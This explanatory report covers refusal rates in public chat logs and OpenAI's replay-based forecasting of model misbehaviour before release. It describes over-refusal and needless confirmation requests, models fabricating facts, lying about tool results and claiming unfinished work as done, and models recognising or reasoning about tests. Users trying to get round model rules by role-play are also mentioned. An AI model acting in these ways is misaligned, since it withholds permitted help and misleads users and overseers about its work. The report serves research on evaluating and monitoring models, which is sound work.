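One developer has reported both a test result and a rough estimate for ordinary use. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam, the company's first openly available model, complied with 81.5% of the harmless requests in its safety tests, so it failed to comply with 18.5%. Beam refused 2.3% of 100,000 prompts from WildChat, which Reflection used as a stand-in for deployment traffic.

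The eightfold gap is in the expected direction, since most people asking for help with an essay give a model no reason to refuse. But the two figures measure different things. WildChat also contains harmful requests, so some of the 2.3% were presumably correct refusals. WildChat's users also wrote their prompts for older chatbots, so the result shows how Beam would respond to those prompts, not what Beam's own users ask.

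The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports second-hand that, in live use, the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes sessions in which the safeguards worked as intended, so it is not an over-refusal rate. Some users still got an answer when the safeguards triggered, because the system could pass their request to an Opus model.

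Public logs provide older figures. *RAW* used a language model to label refusals in English conversations:

| Model | Log | Replies that were refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b-chat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 21.8% |
| Claude-instant-1 | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 13.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 10.1% |
| GPT-4 | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o | WildChat | 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat | 1.9% |

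The paper counts a response as a refusal whether the model cites safety, policy or its own abilities, so these figures include some abstentions. They also do not show that newer models refuse less, because the two sites had different users.

Refusal rates can change greatly when users' requests change. In a sample of WildChat messages with at least a slight sign of risk, one version of GPT-4 Turbo refused 8.4% of opening requests in November 2023 and 25.4% in March 2024. The model and its sampling settings did not change. The date added almost nothing to predictions of refusal based on the content of the prompts, so the rise probably came from a change in what people were asking. Someone who saw only the refusal rate might have concluded that OpenAI had made the model stricter.

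### What users do after a refusal

People prefer an answer to a refusal when they can see both. *RAW* cites a study by Stefan Pasch of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, in which replies normally won 36% of their comparisons but refusals on ethical grounds won only 8%. Voters there usually see another model's answer beside the refusal. Users of an ordinary chatbot have nothing to compare it with and may just leave, which could explain the earlier finding that refusals in chat logs drew no more written complaints than other replies.

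In the user study in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), users reacted most negatively to flat refusals and least negatively to replies that helped with part of the request.

It is hard to measure how many users leave because of a refusal, since people who send risky requests may be less likely to continue even without one. *RAW* uses the randomness in a chatbot's replies to address this. For example, one request for a story in which a cartoon character hypnotises her cousin appears ten times in a GPT-4 Turbo log, and the model refused it nine times and wrote the story once. The method compares what users did after refused and answered requests with similar content and risk scores, so most of the remaining difference should come from the refusal.

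The paper had enough data for 13 combinations of model and log. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect. The adjustment made a large difference for some models. In the raw data for Koala-13b, users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but after adjustment they were only about 3 points less likely. The method assumes that no unmeasured feature of a request affects both the refusal and the user's next step, which cannot be proved from the logs.

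Users who continued the conversation after a refusal mostly kept trying to get what they had asked for. Of the non-empty messages they sent after a refusal, 58% repeated or rephrased the request. Another 20% were attempts to get round the model's rules, for instance by asking it to play a character without any. Only 6.5% of messages after an answered request were such attempts.

In one GPT-3.5 log, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message makes the model reply again, and in a spot check the new reply often contained what the model had just refused to write. A count of refusals would include the first reply even when the user got the content in the next one.

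Repeated attempts make the refusal rate a poor measure of how many people go without help. Suppose 100 people want the same harmless thing and the chatbot refuses all of them. Half give up. The other 50 rephrase the request, and the chatbot helps 25 of them and refuses the other 25, who then leave. The log contains 150 replies, of which 125 (83%) are refusals, but only 75 of the 100 people left without help. If the 50 people who tried again started new conversations, a log without user identifiers would appear to contain 150 people.

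The log also doesn't record what happened to the 75 who left. Some may have found the answer in another chatbot within a minute, and others may have gone without it. Requests that people never made because they expected a refusal are missing too, so the number of logged refusals could fall each month even if the chatbot stayed just as strict.

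## Replaying real conversations through a new model

In August 2025, OpenAI graded answers from its two GPT-5 models that no user had yet received. The error rates were in effect a forecast, and OpenAI does not appear to have reported whether users later saw the same rates. Williams and colleagues have since developed the idea into a method they call deployment simulation. They have an unreleased model write the next reply in real conversations that people had with ChatGPT's current model. They count how often the new replies show a behaviour, then check that forecast by counting again in real traffic after the release.

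### The five steps

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest. What remains is a conversation prefix.
2. The new model writes the next reply to each prefix, in an imitation of the product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
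4. A grader model with fixed instructions labels each new reply for every listed behaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two shares.

Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 for help with a history essay and then asked for three sources. The prefix would consist of the essay question, GPT-5.2's first answer and the request for sources. GPT-5.4 would receive this prefix and write its own list. If its reasoning showed that it had made up one of the sources, the grader would count a case of "fabricated facts".

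Williams and colleagues write r(X→Y) for the share of replies that show a behaviour when model X answers prefixes from model Y's conversations. They write r(X) for the share once people are using X. The forecast is that

r(X) ≈ r(X→Y),

so r(5.4→5.2) predicts how often GPT-5.4 will show the behaviour in traffic.

Reweighting a test requires knowing how common each type of prompt is, and published usage categories are usually too coarse to show this. A replay avoids the problem because a random sample of prefixes already contains every type in roughly its real proportion.

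However, the new model writes only the last reply. If GPT-5.2 invented a battle in its first answer and the user then asked who won it, GPT-5.4 has to respond to a conversation containing a mistake it might never have made. The replay also can't show how a new model's own early mistakes would affect its later replies. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates.

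The researchers applied the method to ChatGPT's "Thinking" models, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, but the researchers fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results. Of the 20 behaviours they tracked, 11 concern forbidden content, the other 9 mostly concern deception, and none is defined simply as giving a false answer.

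The audit's one success so far is finding what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, GPT-5.1's habit of using its browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. A simulation run in retrospect would have revealed this before release. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new misbehaviour would occur in more than about 3 replies per 100,000, and an audit of real traffic found none. That conclusion assumes the audit detects anything that occurs at least 10 times in about 700,000 replies. The audit also covered only misbehaviour, so it could have missed a new kind of honest mistake, such as confusing two drugs with similar names.

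### Picked prompts and ordinary traffic

OpenAI's existing safety test uses Challenging Prompts, real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4 broke the rules on 21% of the harassment prompts. In real traffic, it did so in 63 of every 100,000 replies, so the rate on the test was about 330 times higher. When OpenAI published the prompts, it warned that their error rates do not represent average traffic.

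The forecast from replayed conversations was much closer. Before the release, OpenAI estimated 47 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies, and the researchers later observed 63. An improved version of the simulation lowered the estimate to 37, further from the observed rate.

A selected set of prompts can also make a problem seem to disappear. GPT-5.2 had failed on 7.7% of the prompts about non-violent crime, and GPT-5.4 failed on none of them. In real traffic, the failure rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. GPT-5.4 had stopped failing on the prompts OpenAI had collected, but it still failed on others that users sent.

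Williams and colleagues gave the picked prompts a fairer chance by converting their failure rates into forecasts for traffic. For each behaviour, they fitted the line

log(rate in traffic) = a × log(failure rate on picked prompts) + b

to the results of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then read off a forecast for GPT-5.4. For harassment this gave 48 per 100,000, closer to the truth than the simulation's 37. For non-violent crime it gave 0.7, far below the 11.4 observed. A line through three points has little evidence behind it, and it can go badly wrong when the new model's failure rate is outside the earlier range.

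### Rises and falls

In 13 cases across three releases, a behaviour's rate in traffic changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and the selected prompts did so in 7 (54%).

Three of the six misses by the picked prompts concern extremist content. No model failed on any of those prompts, so the set showed no change, and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as a miss. That is reasonable, since a test that shows no change gives a developer no warning. Without the ties, though, the simulations were right in 9 out of 10 cases and the picked prompts in 7 out of 10, and the two methods differ on only two cases, both about violent crime. Across all 27 comparisons, including small changes, the simulations were right 20 times and the picked prompts 16 times.

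All 13 cases concern forbidden content, because OpenAI has no Challenging Prompts for deception. The 92% is therefore not evidence that replaying conversations predicts failures of knowledge better than a test does. Across all 20 behaviours, including the deceptive ones, the simulations correctly predicted the direction of large changes 84% of the time, but there was no test to compare them against. Williams and colleagues did not compare the simulations with a user-flagged set or a test like SimpleQA, which would have been fairer for hallucination.

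### Forecasting the rate

Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some of the behaviours are over 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that distinguishes common behaviours from rare ones will correlate strongly with the results, even if its individual rates are inaccurate.

The simplest such forecast is that the rate of each behaviour will stay the same. For the 20 behaviours of GPT-5.4, the simulated rates correlate with the observed rates at about 0.88, compared with 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates. The median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both.

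Before the release, the researchers publicly registered three predictions: no new misbehaviour would appear, the simulation would beat the previous model's rates, and it would beat the estimates from picked prompts. They revised the forecasts once after the release but before seeing the results, and corrected two mistakes after seeing them. The table gives the p-value for each of the two comparisons at each stage. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable to the simulation if the two methods were equally good.

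| Stage | Simulation against previous model's rates | Simulation against picked prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts, 6 March 2026 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The simulation did not significantly beat the assumption of no change at any stage. Its revised forecasts scored slightly better on average, but the original forecasts and the corrected analysis scored slightly worse. In the final analysis, the simulation beat the picked prompts with a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say this should not count as confirmation, because they corrected the picked-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes. The correction made the picked prompts look better, so it did not favor the simulation. Still, the only forecasts they made entirely before the release did not significantly beat either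 alternative.

The scoring rule explains much of the first column. For a forecast p and an observed share k, the loss is

−[k × log p + (1 − k) × log(1 − p)],

and a lower loss is better. Under this rule, a given proportional error costs more for a common behaviour. Forecasting half the true rate costs about 100 times as much for something that happens 300 times per 100,000 replies as for something that happens 3 times. The result therefore depends mostly on a few common behaviours, which on this list are forms of deception.

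The simulation had the higher total loss only because of its loss on fabricated facts. The researchers missed this at first because they had mistakenly copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268. Correcting the number raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

Williams and colleagues argue that the method is most useful when rates change a lot. The simulation had the smaller error on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, and on 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is a fair defence, because a forecast of no change can never predict one. But nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change that much.

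A developer can see beforehand which forecasts differ from the present rate. Eight of the 20 differed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the forecast direction of change was right for five of those eight. It was wrong for harassment, calculator hacking and fabricated facts.

### Fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty

Four of the tracked behaviours come closest to failures at the knowledge boundary. The table gives cases per 100,000 replies.

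| Behaviour | What the grader looks for | GPT-5.2, traffic | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | Information presented as true although the model's reasoning indicates that it is not | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Concealed uncertainty | Uncertain or incomplete information presented as certain or complete | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Lying about tools | Misstated or invented results from a tool | 65 | 198 | 207 |
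| Misrepresented work | A claim to have done the task or answered the question without doing so | 256 | 281 | 259 |

The first forecast was that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose by a fifth. The second was that concealed uncertainty would rise by 39%, but it barely changed. In both cases, GPT-5.2's old rate was closer than the forecast to the observed rate. Chance explains very little of the first error, because a sample of about 700,000 real replies would contain over 2,000 cases of fabricated facts, enough to estimate the rate to within about 4%.

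The simulation did much better on lying about tools, for example when a model claims to have found a train time in a search that returned nothing. It correctly forecast that this behaviour would triple. In the scoring, this success almost exactly offset the failure on fabricated facts. The method can evidently predict a large change in a behaviour close to hallucination, but these results don't show how to tell beforehand which of its forecasts to trust.

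The replay also predicted a drop in "confirmation hacking", a behavior related to abstention in which the model asks for needless confirmation or clarification instead of doing the task. GPT-5.2 did this 45 times per 100,000 replies. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 23, and the observed rate was 18. This fits OpenAI's finding on HealthBench that GPT-5.4 asked for context much less often than GPT-5.2. No category covers plain abstention, so the forecasts do not show how often either model told users that it did not know.

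Fabricated facts are also a small part of hallucination. The grader counts a false statement only if the reasoning contains evidence that the model knew better, so it leaves out sincere errors. GPT-5.2 fabricated facts in about 0.3% of replies, while 5.8% of its responses to similar prompts contained a major factual error, according to Aigazine's figures. The two figures come from different graders, but the gap is about twentyfold, so most false answers are almost certainly not fabricated facts in this sense. A model can therefore fabricate more and still be more accurate overall, so the rise in fabricated facts does not contradict OpenAI's report that GPT-5.4 made fewer false claims than GPT-5.2 on user-flagged conversations.

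The measured rate can also change because a model reasons differently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a model's tools failed or its coding task was impossible. GPT-5.5 often stated in its reasoning that it would answer as though its changes had worked. GPT-5.6 Sol more often treated the failure as temporary or planned to disclose it, but in some cases it still presented unverified work as complete. A grader that looks for an admission in the reasoning could flag GPT-5.6 Sol less often even if its replies misled users just as much.

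### False alarms at low rates

If the grader wrongly flags one honest reply in 1,000, it adds 100 cases per 100,000, nearly a third of the 322 observed for fabricated facts. OpenAI acknowledges that its grader for this category has lower precision. If false alarms were equally common in the replay and in traffic, the forecast would still match the later count, but both would overstate the true rate.

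False alarms for fabricated facts may have been more common in real traffic than in the replay. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details causes them, and it removed those details at a different point in each case. In real traffic, GPT-5.4 saw the user's original message, and software removed the details afterwards. If the software deleted a colleague's name from the message but missed it in the reply, the name would look invented to the grader. In the replay, GPT-5.4 never saw the name, so it could not repeat it. This difference would make the forecast too low, which it was, but the explanation is conjecture, and Williams and colleagues do not report testing it.

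### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because users send the new model different prompts, or because the replay is an imperfect copy of the product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also having GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own conversations, once it had some. This gives

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

The left side is the total error, the first bracket is the effect of changed prompts, and the second is the effect of the replay environment.

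Suppose GPT-5.4 shows a behaviour 100 times per 100,000 replies in real traffic, 50 times per 100,000 when it replays its own conversations, and 60 times per 100,000 when it replays GPT-5.2's. The replay environment has halved the rate, and the change of prompts has raised it by a factor of 1.2. The two errors partly cancel, so the forecast is 60% of the true rate.

Flaws in the simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. The worst was for calculator hacking, which the simulation forecast at 1.7 per 100,000 when the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. With a perfect environment, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was generating the replies with different software from the kind that serves ChatGPT's users, and they say they have since fixed this.

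That is encouraging for forecasting hallucination, because a developer can repair its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask. But GPT-5.4 was a modest step from GPT-5.2 within the same product, and the traffic came from only the second and third weeks after its release, when most users were probably still asking the questions they had learned to ask GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

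Web search makes an exact replay difficult. If a user asked about a football result in January and the new model searches for it in March, it will find different pages. For coding agents, where one task can involve hundreds of tool calls, Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A grader was then given one real and one simulated conversation and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 42%, according to OpenAI.

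The researchers ran these tests on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI's own employees. They did not test imitated search results for factual questions, where the model imitating the search engine could invent a result. If the model under test repeated that result, the grader would be measuring the imitator's hallucination.

### Whether a model can tell that it is in a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, which would make the test a poor guide to real use even if its questions were typical. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 by asking a separate copy of the model to judge whether a conversation came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment, and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how someone might oversee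 or grade the model.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy judged the conversation to be a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84% to 76% | 0.12% |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, on the first measure, the copy judged 5.1% of simulated conversations to be tests, almost the same rate as for real ones. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real traffic.

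The 99% figure shows that a model can recognise the tests when asked to look for signs of testing, but not that GPT-5.2 suspected a test while answering. Its reasoning mentioned an alignment test far less often, and never in the tests of ability. The signs were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py. When the copy mistook real conversations for tests, the users were often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

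None of the tests was a set of obscure factual questions like SimpleQA, though one was a mathematics competition. A bare question about who won an engineering award in 2010 probably looks just as much like an exam. If a model has learned in training that exams reward guessing, it might guess more often on such a question than when a user asks it in the middle of a conversation. Nobody appears to have measured this, but a simple test would be to ask the same factual questions with and without real conversation prefixes and compare the abstention rates.

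The poorer forecasts from the Challenging Prompts are more likely due to how OpenAI selected the prompts and the limited evidence behind the fitted lines than to evaluation awareness. Evaluation awareness is an unlikely cause here too, because these prompts are also real messages, and OpenAI notes that its tests from real traffic do not have this problem.

### Replaying WildChat

Outside researchers can't access ChatGPT's recent conversations, but they can replay conversations from the public log WildChat. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations, then used the replies to forecast how often each model would show a behaviour. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. They were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would show a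 behaviour less often, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is a good result for conversations two to three years old, but some of the accuracy comes from the wide range of the rates, as it does for OpenAI's own data. A forecast within a factor of 2.44 can distinguish a behaviour that occurs in one reply in 300 from one in 30,000, but it would be little use for detecting a 20% rise in fabricated facts.

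In their companion post, Sheahan and Carroll add o3 and GPT-5 to the three models in the paper, so the post's figures differ from the paper's. In the post, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the rate in traffic. The researchers singled out six behaviours that seemed most connected with tools and long tasks, including fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty. Errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

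The figure of 37 is hard to reconcile with another in the same post, an average error of a factor of 3.6 across eight behaviours that include these six. No forecast can be off by less than a factor of 1, so the average for the six can be at most about 4.5. The figure of 37 must therefore come from a different kind of average, probably one dominated by a few extreme misses. It is good evidence that forecasts from WildChat are sometimes badly wrong for behaviours of this kind, but it doesn't show that a typical forecast of fabricated facts is off by a factor of 37.

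Outsiders also cannot usually see a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for the same eight behaviours rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. This makes sense, since a confident reply looks the same whether or not the model had doubts. An outside auditor can check whether an answer is false, but will struggle to tell whether the model had reason to doubt it.

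The same method can compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 flag replies as misaligned, without giving it a fixed list of behaviours to look for. They compared the resulting ranking of models with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. The two rankings shared 11 models and put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order.

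The researchers offer two explanations but do not know which is right. Ordinary conversations may reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or both rankings may largely reflect common failures such as hallucination and poor handling of uncertainty. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI's models, although using o3 as the grader hardly changed the order. They could not check the results for other companies' models against those companies' traffic.

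### Later forecasts and outside checks

By July 2026, OpenAI had changed how it uses the simulation. To forecast changes from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, it had both models answer prefixes from GPT-5.5's conversations and compared r(5.6→5.5) with r(5.5→5.5). If a flaw in the replay halves both rates, the ratio between them remains correct, but a flaw that affects one model more than the other would distort it.

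On this basis, OpenAI forecast a 10% fall in concealed uncertainty and a fall of about 30% in misrepresented work. It tested each change at a significance level of 0.1, without adjusting for the number of tests. With 20 behaviours, about two would appear significant by chance if nothing had changed. Rates in the GPT-5.5 replay also differed from that model's real rates for behaviours of this kind by a median factor of 1.5, so a forecast change of 10% is believable only if nearly all of the error affects both models equally.

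The later forecasts also lack the fifth step. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but then changed its software so much that it could no longer compare them fairly with GPT-5.5's traffic. It says it will prioritize such comparisons in future. So far, GPT-5.4 is the only model for which OpenAI has published both a forecast made without seeing the results and a detailed account of how accurate it was.

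Press coverage has been more favorable to the method than the registered test results were. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* reports the 92% and 54% figures but doesn't mention that the method failed to beat the previous model's rates.

No outside group appears to have replicated the forecasts. Anyone with paid access to the models can replay WildChat, but only OpenAI can compare the results with ChatGPT's traffic. For an independent check, OpenAI would have to let an auditor draw the sample from its logs, run the graders and read some of the flagged replies. Other developers could try the method on their own products, which would show whether the errors on fabricated facts are specific to OpenAI's software or common to any replay.
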